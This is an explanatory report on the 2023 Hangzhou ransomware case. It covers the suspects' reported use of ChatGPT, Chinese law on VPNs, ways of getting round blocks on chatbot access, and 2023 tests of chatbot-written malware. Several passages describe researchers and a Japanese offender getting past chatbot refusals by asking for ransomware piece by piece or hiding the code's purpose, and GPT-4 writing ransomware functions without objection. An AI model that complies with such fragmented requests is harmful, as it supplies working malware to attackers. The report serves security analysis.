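# The 2023 Hangzhou ransomware case and the use of ChatGPT

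## What happened in Hangzhou, and how did the case end?

In the 2023 Hangzhou ransomware case, four people with a background in cybersecurity attacked company computer systems, demanded payment in cryptocurrency and reportedly used ChatGPT to improve their malicious program. The case began in November 2023, when a company complained to police in Hangzhou, the capital of Zhejiang province in eastern China. The South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, described the arrests that followed as the first in China over ransomware developed with ChatGPT's help. In May 2025, a news outlet reported that a Hangzhou court had sent four defendants to prison in what is very probably the same case.

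Ransomware is malicious software that makes a victim's files or systems unusable so that the attacker can demand payment to restore them. It usually encrypts the files, scrambling them so that they can be read only with a key the attacker holds. Some attackers also threaten to publish or delete data. The Hangzhou attackers asked for Tether (USDT), a cryptocurrency designed to be worth one US dollar per unit, which avoids Bitcoin's price swings. ChatGPT is a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released at the end of 2022. It runs on a large language model, an AI system that generates text and computer code in response to written requests. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, though some users there found ways to access it.

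### The attack and the arrests

On 20 November 2023, a company in Hangzhou's Shangcheng district told local police that ransomware had hit its servers and that its systems could no longer run normally. The attackers demanded 20,000 Tether, worth about 20,000 US dollars. Two English-language articles give nearly identical accounts of what the police did next. *Criminal suspects using ChatGPT to blackmail arrested in E China's Hangzhou* (2023) appeared in Global Times, a state-run newspaper, and *Hangzhou Cracks Major Ransomware Case* appeared in Pandaily, which covers Chinese technology.

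The district's internet police set up a technical task force, which searched the affected servers and extracted the malicious program for analysis. Both outlets call the program a Trojan, meaning software that enters a machine in disguise. The task force also examined the cryptocurrency addresses that the attackers had used for the extortion. Such an address does not carry a name, but anyone can see its transfers on a public ledger, and investigators can sometimes trace the money to an exchange that has checked its customer's identity. The police did not disclose whether they found their suspects this way. They mentioned only "multidimensional assessments" of the addresses, and said that these and the analysis of the program had together led them to identify two people.

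Police arrested those two in Hohhot, the capital of the Inner Mongolia region in northern China, on 30 November, ten days after the complaint. The next day they arrested two more people in Beijing. The Hangzhou police made the case public on 28 December, and the state news agency Xinhua reported it the same day.

### The suspects and their reported confession

Global Times reported that all four suspects held qualifications in network security and had worked for large internet technology companies. The police did not name the companies or specify the qualifications or jobs. With that background, the suspects would not have needed a chatbot to explain what ransomware was.

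The South China Morning Post, quoting Xinhua, reported that the suspects admitted to writing versions of the ransomware, optimising the program "with the help of ChatGPT", using software to scan targets' machines for known weaknesses, breaking in, planting the ransomware and carrying out the extortion. These are the usual steps in a ransomware attack, and ChatGPT is mentioned only at the building stage. The police did not explain what "optimising" involved or which of the four suspects had done it.

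Pandaily presented the same six items as tasks for which the group's members were responsible, without mentioning an admission. The difference may be only a matter of translation, but the confession did reach the public indirectly. Suspects in custody spoke to police, the police briefed the media, and state media published a one-sentence list. The coverage included no statement from the suspects or their lawyers, and no court had yet tested the evidence.

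Outsiders still cannot check the claim about ChatGPT. Researchers have no public sample of the malware to compare with known ransomware, and no chat log showing what the suspects asked for and what they got back. The company that called the police remains anonymous.

The evidence is narrower than the number of articles about the arrests may suggest. The South China Morning Post relied on Xinhua for the facts of the attack, and SiliconANGLE's *Chinese authorities arrest four in ransomware case involving ChatGPT* (2023) relied on the South China Morning Post and Global Times. Both retell one police account, and both introduced errors. The South China Morning Post placed all four arrests in late November, although the two in Beijing took place on 1 December. SiliconANGLE placed the victim in "Zhenjiang Province", which does not exist; Zhenjiang is a city in the neighbouring province of Jiangsu.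 GBHackers' *Four Cyber Criminals Convicted of Spreading ChatGPT-Assisted Ransomware* makes a more serious error, because its headline reports convictions while its text describes people whom police had only taken into custody. It also misreports the two suspects arrested in Inner Mongolia as "two other locations" there.

### The verdict reported in May 2025

The outcome became known through a short item from the cryptocurrency news outlet ChainCatcher, *A digital currency extortion case in Hangzhou is being heard* (19 May 2025). ChainCatcher attributed its information to the newspaper Guangzhou Daily, so the account is second-hand at best. Despite the headline, the item reports that the Shangcheng District People's Court had "recently" sentenced four defendants to terms of between three years and seven and a half years for extortion and infringing citizens' personal information. This was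 a first-instance judgment, which may still be appealed. ChainCatcher gave no exact date for the judgment and did not mention an appeal.

According to ChainCatcher, the "main culprit", surnamed Qi, and the others had been cybersecurity engineers. They first made money by illegally using software to collect personal information in bulk. At the end of 2023 they switched to ransomware, encrypting companies' files and demanding cryptocurrency. Police found that they had attacked two other companies and put the total extorted at more than 330,000 yuan. The group routed its traffic through proxy servers abroad to avoid being traced, and it used "AI" to optimise the code, though ChainCatcher did not name ChatGPT.

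Some of the 330,000 yuan probably came from the other victims. The ransom of 20,000 Tether was worth a little over 140,000 yuan at the late 2023 exchange rate of roughly 7.1 yuan to the dollar. Even if the company that went to the police paid in full, which has not been reported, about 190,000 yuan must have come from elsewhere. Because the wording is brief, it is also unclear whether the attackers collected the entire 330,000 yuan or demanded part of it without receiving it.

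### Why this is very probably the same case

No report explicitly connects the 2025 sentences with the 2023 ChatGPT arrests, but matching details suggest a connection, and a third document supports this inference. In January 2025 the Ministry of Public Security, which runs China's police, published eight model cases from its campaign against hacking, reprinted in Huanqiu's *三甲医院专家号被“抢号”、非法侵入财务电脑……公安部公布8起典型案例* (2025). The first case, from an investigation in Hangzhou, involves a group of four led by a person surnamed Qi.

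| | Police account, December 2023 (Global Times, Pandaily) | Ministry list, January 2025 (Huanqiu) | Verdict report, May 2025 (ChainCatcher) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Shangcheng district police, Hangzhou | Hangzhou police | Shangcheng District People's Court, Hangzhou |
| Group | Four people, one surnamed Qi | Four people, led by Qi | Four people, Qi the "main culprit" |
| Profession | Security qualifications, past work at large technology companies | Not given | Former cybersecurity engineers |
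| Victims | One company, unnamed | A pharmaceutical company and others | Companies, including two "other" ones |
| Start of the attacks | Not given; complaint on 20 November 2023 | From August 2023 | End of 2023 |
| Arrests | 30 November in Hohhot, 1 December in Beijing | January 2024, place not given | December 2023 in Inner Mongolia, Beijing and elsewhere |
| AI | ChatGPT | Not mentioned | "AI" |

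The first account and the verdict probably concern the same group. Both describe a team of four cybersecurity professionals, one of them named Qi, who used AI to tune their ransomware and were arrested in Inner Mongolia and Beijing. Both also place the case with the authorities of the same city district at almost the same time. The surname is weaker evidence than it seems, because "Qi" in Latin letters can stand for several different Chinese surnames. The strongest evidence is the combination of district, profession and places of arrest.

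The ministry's entry is harder to reconcile, because it says police caught the four in January 2024. The ministry may have meant their formal arrest. Under Chinese criminal procedure, police can first detain a suspect and then need a prosecutor's approval for a formal arrest, which may come as late as 37 days after the detention. For people detained on 30 November, that period would have run into early January. But the ministry used an everyday word for catching someone, not the legal term for formal arrest, so the date may be a mistake. The starting dates also differ, perhaps partly because the ministry's "since August 2023" covers the development of the ransomware as well as the intrusions.

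If the entry does describe the same group, it gives the only published hint about a victim's identity. It describes the victim as a pharmaceutical company in Hangzhou that could not operate normally and suffered what the ministry called serious losses. According to the entry, the ministry's cybersecurity bureau also used the case to warn more than 600 companies with security weaknesses and guide them in fixing the flaws. The ministry did not mention AI in the list, which was meant to show off police work against hackers.

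The offences also differ: the ministry filed the case under illegally obtaining data from computer systems and illegally controlling such systems, whereas ChainCatcher reported convictions for extortion and for infringing personal information. This is weak evidence that the cases are different, because prosecutors and judges can choose a different offence from the one police investigated. A court can treat a break-in as the means of committing extortion and convict the attackers of extortion.

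### How the sentences fit the law

Article 274 of China's Criminal Law sets three levels of punishment for extortion, depending mainly on the sum. A "relatively large" amount, or repeated extortion, brings up to three years in prison or a lighter penalty. A "huge" amount or other serious circumstances bring three to ten years, and an "especially huge" amount or especially serious circumstances bring ten years or more. In 2013 the country's highest court and highest prosecution office set ranges within which each province could choose its own thresholds: 2,000 to 5,000 yuan for the lowest level, 30,000 to 100,000 for the middle one and 300,000 to 500,000 for the highest.

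The reported total of more than 330,000 yuan is "huge" anywhere in China and would be "especially huge" in a province with a low threshold. The longest sentence, seven and a half years, suggests that the court either placed the extortion on the middle level or placed it on the highest and then found grounds to go below ten years. Chinese law provides for lighter punishment of accomplices who played a minor part and of defendants who confess, which may explain why one member of the group received only three years. ChainCatcher did not match the sentences to the defendants, though the longest presumably went to Qi.

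The second crime falls under Article 253-1, which covers illegally selling, providing or obtaining personal information. Serious cases carry up to three years in prison, and especially serious ones carry three to seven. When a court convicts someone of several crimes, it fixes a term for each and sets a total that is at least as long as the longest single term and no longer than the sum of all the terms. A term of seven and a half years exceeds the maximum for the personal-information offence, so whoever received it must also have been punished for extortion. It is unknown how much of the term was for the ransomware and how much was for the earlier scraping.

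ifeng's *男子吃完烤肉用AI生成假病历向餐厅索赔，法院判了* (2026) reports a much smaller case that is useful for comparison. In June 2026, a court in Shanghai's Yangpu district sentenced a man who had used AI software to forge medical records and then demanded "medical expenses" from restaurants. He had obtained 2,500 yuan and tried to get some 7,000 more. The court counted the amount as "relatively large" and gave him four months' detention, suspended, and a fine of 2,000 yuan. He had repaid the money, and his victims had forgiven him. The Hangzhou group took more than 130 times as much, from companies whose systems it had disabled, and was also sentenced for a second crime. Its prison terms are consistent with those facts, so there is no need to assume that the court added anything for the use of AI.

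## How could the suspects use ChatGPT in China, and was that illegal?

None of the police-based reports, including those in Global Times and Pandaily, explains how the four suspects reached ChatGPT. Some later articles say they used a VPN (virtual private network), which routes a user's traffic through another computer, often in another country. That is a reasonable guess, because many people in China reached ChatGPT this way in 2023, but there were other routes. Connecting through an unapproved VPN broke regulations from 1996 that carry a modest fine. China's 2023 rules on generative AI set penalties for providers of such services, and no report shows that a court punished the four for using one.

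### Two barriers

In 2023, both OpenAI and the Chinese state restricted access to ChatGPT from mainland China. OpenAI did not offer its services there and, the South China Morning Post reported, blocked internet protocol (IP) addresses from China and Hong Kong. An IP address is a number that identifies an internet connection, and a company can usually tell from it which country a visitor is in. Users also needed a phone number from a supported region. As of July 2024, OpenAI had not publicly explained why it excluded China, according to ABC News' *Hong Kong is testing out its own ChatGPT-style tool*.

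China blocks and filters foreign internet services through the Great Firewall. IANS's *Internet censorship deepens in China as universities tighten surveillance of students* (2026) describes how it combines technical blocking with legal duties for Chinese platforms and internet providers. Regulators used both against ChatGPT. By March 2023, people in China could not open it without a VPN. In February, according to the Indian news site ThePrint, regulators had told Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, and the payments company Ant Group not to offer access to ChatGPT on their platforms. State media were accusing the chatbot of helping the US government spread disinformation. Beijing police also warned that February that ChatGPT could "commit crimes and spread rumours", but political content seems to have been the main worry.

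### The usual ways around them

Both barriers were easy to get around. Over a dozen students told the news agency AFP how they used ChatGPT in *China's students leap Great Firewall to get homework help from ChatGPT* (Hong Kong Free Press, 2023). Several had used a VPN or bought a foreign phone number online. One retailer sold American numbers for 5.5 yuan, about 80 US cents, and Indian ones for less than one yuan. The youngest student in the article was eleven, and her family had used a VPN for years.

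Other people paid an intermediary. Dozens of WeChat accounts connected their chat windows to OpenAI's programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. Their customers needed neither a VPN nor a foreign phone number, according to Feng's *ChatGPT ban*, an early 2023 article about the closure of several such services. The trade continued after the closures. Two of the services sent their users to new accounts, and in March AFP found a service that charged one yuan per question.

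A market in accounts also grew up on Taobao, China's largest e-commerce platform. *How to Use Banned US Models in China*, Qian's 2025 survey of that market, found shared accounts, private accounts and resold API access for sale. The most popular seller of Claude, a chatbot made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, had more than 50,000 transactions. Taobao censored listings for ChatGPT much more heavily than those for other American models, but buyers could still find them. These observations date from more than a year after the attack, so they are only indirect evidence of what the suspects could have bought in 2023.

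### What the overseas proxy servers suggest

The only technical clue comes from ChainCatcher's report on the verdict, which mentions that the group used proxy servers abroad. A proxy relays traffic much as a VPN does, so the destination computer receives the proxy's address instead of the user's. The known victim was a company in Hangzhou, so the attackers probably didn't need to leave China's network to reach it. They may have used foreign proxies to hinder the police, who would then have to seek records from a foreign company.

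The same servers could have carried requests to ChatGPT. If they were in a country that OpenAI served, the requests would have appeared to come from there. Former cybersecurity engineers who already routed their connections through foreign servers would have found this easy. But ChainCatcher linked the proxies to concealment, not to ChatGPT, and one of the four may just as well have used an ordinary commercial VPN, a purchased account or a WeChat service.

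The access route also affects how much outsiders can learn from the confession. Qian found that some Taobao sellers passed off Chinese models as American ones. If the suspects went through an intermediary, they could have honestly told police that they had used ChatGPT when a different model had answered them.

### What Chinese law said

Whether the suspects broke the law by using ChatGPT depends on whether one means the connection abroad or the use of the chatbot.

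The connection falls under the Chinese State Council's *Provisional Management Regulations for the International Connection of Computer Information Networks* (1996). Article 6 requires international connections to run through the state's public telecommunications network and forbids organisations and individuals to set up or use other channels. Article 10 requires users, including individuals, to connect through an approved access network. Police can warn violators, order them to disconnect and fine them up to 15,000 yuan. The current version, the State Council's *Provisional Regulation of the People's Republic of China* (2024), keeps these provisions and adds that police can confiscate illegal earnings.

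Police have applied Article 6 to VPN users, though it is not obvious that it covers them, because the regulations are older than consumer VPNs and a VPN user's data still travels over the state's cables. In December 2018 a man in the southern city of Shaoguan was fined 1,000 yuan for using a circumvention app. Police relied on Articles 6 and 14 of the 1996 regulations, according to the Indian newspaper Business Standard. Such cases were uncommon. Police mostly went after people who developed or sold the tools and largely tolerated private use that did not challenge the state, according to Lingua Sinica, a publication on Chinese media. Companies had reason to be more careful. The law firm King & Wood Mallesons warned of "compliance risks" for those that built or rented VPNs to reach OpenAI's services.

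China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect on 15 August 2023, about three months before the Hangzhou company went to the police. They apply to those who provide generated text, images or other content to the public in mainland China. Article 4 requires both providers and users to obey the law, but the penalties in Article 21 are for providers. The Measures do not ban the use of foreign chatbots.

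Article 20 provides a different remedy for services from abroad. If one does not meet Chinese requirements, the internet regulator notifies other authorities, which take "technical measures and other necessary measures". In practice this means blocking the service, not prosecuting its users. The April 2023 draft did not include this article, according to the Library of Congress' *China: Generative AI Measures Finalized* (2023). The government also dropped the draft's requirement that providers make users register under their real names, and its specific fine of up to 100,000 yuan.

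These texts suggest that someone who used ChatGPT through a VPN in late 2023 committed an administrative violation by connecting, but probably not by asking an ordinary question. A customer of a WeChat intermediary was in a safer legal position because the operator made the foreign connection. The operator probably counted as a provider, since Article 22 includes services offered through programming interfaces. This mix of rules is presumably why the South China Morning Post placed ChatGPT in a "legal grey area". None of these rules protects a person who uses ChatGPT's answers to write ransomware, which is a crime whatever tool the writer uses.

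### The mistaken claim about the charges

A different version of the case appeared in English within a day of the police announcement. Cybersecurity Insiders' *China arrests 4 people who developed ChatGPT based ransomware* (2023) claimed that the charges were for fraudulent use of a foreign AI service, not for the malware or the disruption it caused. HEAL Security, another security website, published a shorter version of the same claim. Both also stated, without a source, that the suspects used VPNs.

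Cybersecurity Insiders credited the story to the South China Morning Post, which had written only that Xinhua's report did not mention whether the use of ChatGPT was part of the charges. The website seems to have presented an open question as settled. It made other errors too. It placed three arrests in Beijing instead of two, and the fourth in Mongolia, an independent country, instead of Inner Mongolia. It also connected three of the detainees with deepfakes, perhaps because the newspaper's article mentioned an unrelated deepfake fraud case in Hong Kong.

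The suspects were reportedly convicted of extortion and infringing personal information, which does not support the claim. Police may also have imposed a small fine for the foreign connection, and a short news item could easily leave that out. But the prison terms of three years and more cannot have come from the regulations on unapproved connections, because the heaviest penalty they allow for one is a fine of 15,000 yuan.

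### What has changed since 2023

OpenAI tightened its restrictions first. In June 2024 it told developers in China that it would start blocking their access to its API, and a spokeswoman confirmed "additional steps" against traffic from unsupported regions, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Warns it Will Block Access to AI Tools From China* (2024). The block took effect on 9 July and included Hong Kong. Chen wrote in *Tech war* that Chinese developers had until then used proxies and servers abroad to get around the restrictions. Chinese AI companies immediately offered to take on the affected customers. The block threatened businesses that had built products on OpenAI's models, but it changed less for people who used the ChatGPT website through a VPN. Microsoft's Azure cloud also kept offering OpenAI's models to Chinese business customers from data centres outside the mainland, as Qian found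 in 2025. In 2026 OpenAI still left China and Hong Kong off its list of supported countries and warned that people could lose their accounts for using or offering its services in unsupported places.

OpenAI also banned individual users. *Vixen and Keyhole Panda* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the closure of ChatGPT accounts that the company had linked to two hacking groups, which others had publicly attributed to the Chinese state. The users had asked for help with writing scripts to scan servers or guess passwords, setting up VPNs, and running models such as the Chinese DeepSeek on their own machines. OpenAI did not explain how they had gained access to ChatGPT, but they had used it long enough for the company to study their methods. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* reports a ban on another user, "possibly using a VPN" from China, who wanted promotional material for a social media monitoring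 tool. As "possibly" suggests, a provider that detects misuse may still be unsure where the user is.

China has made VPNs harder to use. ChinaFile's *Leaked Documents Show the Success of China's VPN Crackdown* (2026) describes them as less accessible to average internet users than they once were. Chinascope, which translates and summarises Chinese news, reported that in April 2026 a technology company in Suzhou received notice that the authorities would cut unapproved cross-border connections without a grace period, and that companies in Shaanxi province had to stop all overseas traffic. The same month LetsVPN, a well-known circumvention service, announced that it was leaving mainland China. According to the *Digital Rights Report*, a digest by the group Human Rights in China, LetsVPN's engineers had adjusted their systems almost hourly for 20 days and failed to restore reliable connections.

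Individual users also came under more pressure. Police in Ezhou fined a man 200 yuan for reaching TikTok and X through a proxy, and a man in nearby Xiaogan had to pay 500 yuan after ten officers raided his home. From September 2026, universities in several provinces warned students that using a VPN for any purpose was illegal. *【立此存照】“使用即违法”* (2026), a China Digital Times timeline compiled from a dissident X account's posts, includes two examples from the province where the ransomware case took place. An institute in Hangzhou told students that even reaching blocked sites by roaming with a foreign SIM card was illegal, and a college in Yiwu awarded a 170,000-yuan contract for a system that would log cross-border browsing by account and recognise at least 200 circumvention services. A draft Cybercrime Law might add to the pressure, although Bitter Winter, a magazine on human rights in China,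 considered it unclear whether the law would make VPN use a crime.

### What a geographic block can do

Even so, people in China could generally use ChatGPT with a VPN, a foreign phone number and an international payment method, according to *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions*, published by the magazine WIRED in June 2026. Anthropic went further than OpenAI and closed accounts that it suspected people in China of controlling. It also started asking some customers for a photo ID, according to Osawa in *Anthropic's ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders*. Users complained of sudden suspensions, and many turned to "transfer stations", intermediaries that buy API access abroad and resell it in China. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* (2026) describes the supply chain that has grown around these intermediaries, which includes account farms, sellers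 of phone numbers and brokers of false identities.

A block by location therefore works mainly on people who do not care enough to get around it. It makes access more expensive, inconvenient and unreliable, and gives the provider a simple ground for closing an account. These obstacles affect a large population. HRIC's *Digital Rights Report* (2026) cited an analysis showing that fewer people in China circumvented the firewall than many advocates had hoped. But criminals are a small and motivated group. The four Hangzhou suspects were security professionals for whom a foreign phone number cost less than a dollar, and they could expect a ransom of 20,000 dollars.

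The block can make misuse harder to notice. Some resellers combine requests from many customers, so the provider sees a single busy account that may represent hundreds of people. Closing it cuts them all off without identifying the one who was writing malware. Article 14 of the Interim Measures, by contrast, requires Chinese providers to act against users who break the law, keep records and report them to the authorities. A foreign chatbot may therefore have been safer for a criminal in China.

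By 2026 he also had less need of one. Qian told WIRED that Chinese models were six to nine months behind American ones, with a clear gap in coding. They were still far ahead of the 2023 version of ChatGPT. People can also run some of the best Chinese models on their own hardware, where no provider sees the requests.

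## How much could ChatGPT have added to the attack?

ChatGPT probably added little that the four suspects could not have done themselves, though it may have saved them time. They reportedly used it only to optimise their program. Former cybersecurity engineers could do the rest of a ransomware attack with ordinary tools. In 2023 tests, ChatGPT's older model wrote unreliable malicious code, while the newer one could guide a beginner to a basic working program.

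### The stages of the attack

The suspects' reported confession covers six activities, from writing the ransomware to demanding payment.

Ransomware normally encrypts files with a public key, and only the attacker's private key can decrypt them. The program must also leave the computer working so that the victim can read the ransom note. The suspects admitted to writing "versions" of ransomware, which could mean a program of their own or a modified copy of someone else's. Criminals in China did not have to write ransomware from scratch. 360 Digital Security Group's *2023 年勒索软件流行态势报告* (2024), a Chinese security company's annual review, describes a growing trade in which developers supply ransomware to other criminals for a share of the proceeds, and reports that the encryption in different ransomware families was becoming more alike.

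Companies run vulnerability scans on their own systems to find outdated software and other flaws, so the suspects probably knew the tools from work. Attackers get in by exploiting one of these flaws or logging in with a stolen or guessed password, and then try to gain administrator rights. Weak passwords for remote connections and databases were still the main way into Chinese victims' systems in 2023, according to 360, although attacks through software flaws were increasing.

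Planting the ransomware means copying it to the victim's machines and running it. Attackers often do this when few people are at work, because encrypting many files takes time and staff may notice. Unless the victim negotiates, demanding payment takes little more than a note with a sum and a cryptocurrency address. A chatbot can help an attacker write in a foreign language, but the known victim was a company in the suspects' own country. *Ransomware Uses AI to Amp Up Negotiations* (Uren, 2026) describes how some criminals now use AI to find material that puts pressure on victims during negotiations. Neither the police nor the media reported this in the Hangzhou case.

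### What "optimising" could mean

Journalists often gave ChatGPT a larger role than the confession did. Both the South China Morning Post and SiliconANGLE wrote that police had arrested the four for "developing ransomware with the help of ChatGPT". Hackread's headline was *China Arrests Four Who Weaponized ChatGPT for Ransomware*. Optimising a program is part of developing it, so "developing" is not exactly wrong, but readers could easily conclude that ChatGPT had written the ransomware. All three articles went on to report the confession, which lists writing the program and improving it with ChatGPT separately. Pandaily kept to "optimize the program", even in its headline.

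In the strict sense, optimising code means making it run faster or use less memory. Faster ransomware leaves defenders less time to interrupt the encryption. But people also use the word loosely for almost any improvement, so the suspects may have asked ChatGPT to find errors, simplify untidy code, add a function or adapt the program to another operating system. They may also have wanted to hide it from antivirus software.

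Only ChainCatcher hints at disguise, mentioning the AI-optimised code and the overseas proxy servers together as signs of the group's "strong anti-investigation awareness". But that is one sentence in a translated summary of a newspaper report, and the summary's writer may have put two technical details side by side without meaning to link them.

ChatGPT's strengths in 2023 suggest more ordinary help. In *Will ChatGPT start writing killer malware?*, a February 2023 interview on WeLiveSecurity, the security company ESET's news site, the expert called ChatGPT "quite good" at debugging and optimising code, but did not know how well it could obfuscate code (make it hard to read or recognise). Debugging or speeding up the program is therefore a reasonable guess, but there is no evidence from the case itself to decide between the possibilities.

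The Hangzhou police gave less detail about how ChatGPT helped than was reported in a later Japanese case, which makes its contribution harder to judge. In February 2025, Tokyo police arrested three teenagers who had allegedly used their own program to log in to a mobile phone company's system and take out phone contracts. According to Trend Micro's Japanese site, they reportedly used a chatbot to make the work more efficient and speed up processing.

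### What the four could have done without it

Security researchers use the word uplift for how much more an attacker can do with an AI system than with the other tools and skills available to them. Uplift depends on the person as well as the AI, since a clear explanation of encryption may greatly help a beginner but be worthless to an engineer. In the Hangzhou case, it depends on what these four people could have achieved without ChatGPT.

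The suspects could probably have carried out the whole attack without ChatGPT. Where they lacked experience, they could have searched programming forums for help, copied published code or obtained finished ransomware from other criminals. MalwareTech's *A Realistic Look at Implications of ChatGPT for Cybercrime* (2023) argues that writing code is only one part of programming. A programmer also has to know what to build, how to build it and where the design will fail, and a chatbot could not replace that knowledge. The suspects had much of this knowledge, which would have helped them ask ChatGPT precise questions and notice its mistakes, but also meant that they needed its answers less.

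The group may still have saved time. If ChatGPT found an error in a few minutes that an engineer would have needed a day to find, the group could have started its attacks earlier or used the day to work on another victim. That would count as uplift, though of a different kind from enabling people to commit a crime they otherwise couldn't.

### What researchers found in 2023

Security companies were testing ChatGPT's ability to write malware at the time of the attack. *A Closer Look at ChatGPT's Role in Automated Malware Creation* (Chierzi, 2023) was published six days before the Hangzhou company went to the police. The researchers tested whether GPT-3.5, the model most easily available for free, could produce ready-to-use malware without human help. They asked for short pieces of code, each based on a technique from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Asking for separate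 functions instead of a complete malicious program was enough to get around ChatGPT's safeguards.

The code was poor. About 42% of the pieces did what the researchers had asked, another 10% did so partly, and 48% failed. Errors appeared in 43%, including some that otherwise worked. Every piece needed changes, from a new file path to different program logic, before it would run properly. The model succeeded most often on techniques for exploring a victim's system (77%) and least often on those for evading its defences (20%). The study gives only percentages, so it is hard to judge how reliable the figures for individual categories are.

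Trend Micro, the security company behind the study, concluded that GPT-3.5 could not automate the creation of malware but could speed up the work of experienced malware programmers. The Hangzhou suspects were more like those programmers than like beginners. However, GPT-3.5 would have been unreliable for hiding their program from antivirus software. Trend Micro thought it might alter code enough to defeat detection based on a known file's exact fingerprint, but that tools that monitor a program's behaviour would probably still catch it.

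In March 2023, Mark Stockley of the security company Malwarebytes played the part of a beginner trying to write ransomware with ChatGPT. He had never written any and could not program in C, the language criminals most often use for it. ChatGPT refused when he asked for ransomware outright. He then requested the functions one at a time, starting with harmless ones, and got nearly everything he wanted, including a ransom note, but the resulting code was useless. ThreatDown's *ChatGPT happy to write ransomware, just really bad at it*, his account on the company's business site, describes code that broke off in the middle, switched between C and Python, and lost functions he had already added. Stockley thought that anyone skilled enough to repair it might as well write the program from scratch, and that criminals could get ransomware more easily elsewhere.

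He repeated the experiment with GPT-4 on 30 November, the day police arrested the first two suspects in Hohhot, and changed his mind. In ThreatDown's *Will ChatGPT write ransomware?*, he reported that ChatGPT kept writing in C throughout and raised no objection to any function, including the ransom note. When the code would not compile into a program the computer could run, he described each error to ChatGPT and it eventually found a solution. The result was basic ransomware that encrypted two folders on his own machine. He estimated that ChatGPT had reduced what could have been days of troubleshooting to an hour or two.

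Stockley now believed that ChatGPT could lower the barrier to cybercrime, but he expected it to help absolute beginners more than established criminals, who already had mature ransomware and a network of partners. His experiment also left out the hardest part of a real attack, breaking into someone's system. *An Attacker's Dream?* describes seven malware programs and two attack tools that Pa Pa, Tanizaki and other university researchers developed using ChatGPT, another OpenAI model and Auto-GPT, an agent that writes its own prompts.

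The difference between the two models matters for Hangzhou because nobody has reported which one the suspects used. GPT-4 had been available to paying users since March 2023. The suspects would have had to check and repair much of what GPT-3.5 gave them, while GPT-4 could have been a capable debugging assistant, though they already knew how to debug. Current models are far better at programming than either, so the failure rates from 2023 don't show what a criminal could get from a chatbot today.

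### A beginner in Japan and professionals in the United States

Two criminal cases from the same year allow a rough comparison. In Japan, Ryuki Hayashi, an unemployed 25-year-old from Kawasaki with no IT background, created a ransomware-like program around 31 March 2023. He combined answers from several AI systems, according to The Japan News' *Japanese arrested for creating virus using generative AI systems* (2024). Prosecutors said he had used an "unofficial version of ChatGPT". He reportedly picked services with weak safeguards and concealed what the code was for. Arab News reported that he told police he wanted to "earn easy money" and thought he "could do anything" with AI.

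On 25 October 2024 the Tokyo District Court found Hayashi guilty of creating a computer virus and sentenced him to three years in prison, suspended for four years. Prosecutors had asked for four years in prison. *In legal first, Japan convicts man of abusing AI to generate ransomware* (Dissent, 2024) relays a report that he was the first person in Japan convicted of a crime involving generative AI.

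The man arrested in Tokyo seems never to have used the program. CyberInsider's *Tokyo police arrest man for creating ransomware using AI* reported that police found it while investigating him for an unrelated fraud involving a SIM card contract, and that no victim or ransom demand came to light. La Nación's *Arrestan en Tokio a un hombre acusado de crear un virus informático* (2024) reported that police did not believe he had used it. The case therefore shows that a man without training could obtain malicious code from chatbots in early 2023, but not that he could have broken into a company, planted the code and collected a ransom.

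In the American case, by contrast, the attackers were skilled and, as far as anyone has reported, did not use a chatbot. Ryan Goldberg, Kevin Martin and Angelo Martino all worked in cybersecurity. Between April and December 2023 they attacked several American organisations with BlackCat, an existing type of ransomware. They did not have to write the ransomware themselves, because BlackCat's administrators provided it, along with a platform for extortion, in return for 20% of any ransom, according to the US Department of Justice's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*. One victim paid about $1.2 million in Bitcoin, which left the three men roughly $320,000 each before they laundered it.

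Goldberg and Martin each received four years in prison in April 2026, and Martino received 70 months in July. Holt (2026) reported in *A ransomware negotiator who colluded with attackers to scam victims was sentenced* that Martino had also worked as a ransomware negotiator and passed confidential information about the victims to their attackers, and that officials said he had helped scam victims out of more than $75 million. The Department of Justice does not mention a chatbot in its account of the attacks. Prosecutors did not need to prove that the men used one, so one of them may still have done so.

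The Hangzhou suspects had much more in common with these three men than with Hayashi. The American case suggests that people with their background could extort large sums in 2023 without AI, and it gives a rough idea of how much having their own ransomware was worth. A 20% commission on the 20,000 Tether demanded in Hangzhou would have been 4,000 Tether. If a similar supplier had accepted the group, its members could have paid that amount instead of writing and optimising ransomware themselves. Hayashi had more to gain from a chatbot because he could not write the code himself, but he gained nothing beyond the code.

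Comparing these three cases cannot show how much AI helped, however. The attackers differed in skill, targets, partners, software and luck, so something other than AI may explain their different outcomes. All of them were caught, and criminals who escaped may have used chatbots more or less effectively than they did. Measuring the effect properly would require an experiment in which people of similar skill attempted the same task, some with a chatbot and some without, and researchers compared how many in each group succeeded and how long they took.

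### Evidence that would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be the suspects' chat logs, with dates and the name of the model. The logs would show whether the suspects asked for faster encryption, help fixing an error or a way past antivirus software, and whether ChatGPT gave them a usable answer. Police may have found such logs on the suspects' devices. OpenAI may also have had a copy, unless the suspects used a reseller.

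To see what the suspects did with ChatGPT's answers, analysts could run versions of the ransomware from before and after the changes and compare their speed, their errors and how often antivirus software detected them. If the earlier version already encrypted files reliably, the group had working ransomware before ChatGPT improved it. If it did not, ChatGPT may have mattered more, although the four engineers might have fixed it themselves with a few more days' work.

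The full judgment would probably be less technical, but it could show who used the AI, what they used it for and what evidence the court relied on. It might also clarify whether "AI" in the report on the verdict meant ChatGPT.

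## What did the case bring to the debate over chatbots and cybercrime?

The Hangzhou arrests added little evidence to the debate. Newspapers presented them as China's first ransomware case involving ChatGPT, and some took them as proof that a feared misuse was now happening. But the police had described security professionals improving a program, which fits the view that chatbots mostly save skilled criminals time. Few writers seem to have cited the case since. Attacks from 2025 and 2026, in which AI systems did far more, offer better evidence.

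### Warnings, a first detention and criminal chatbots

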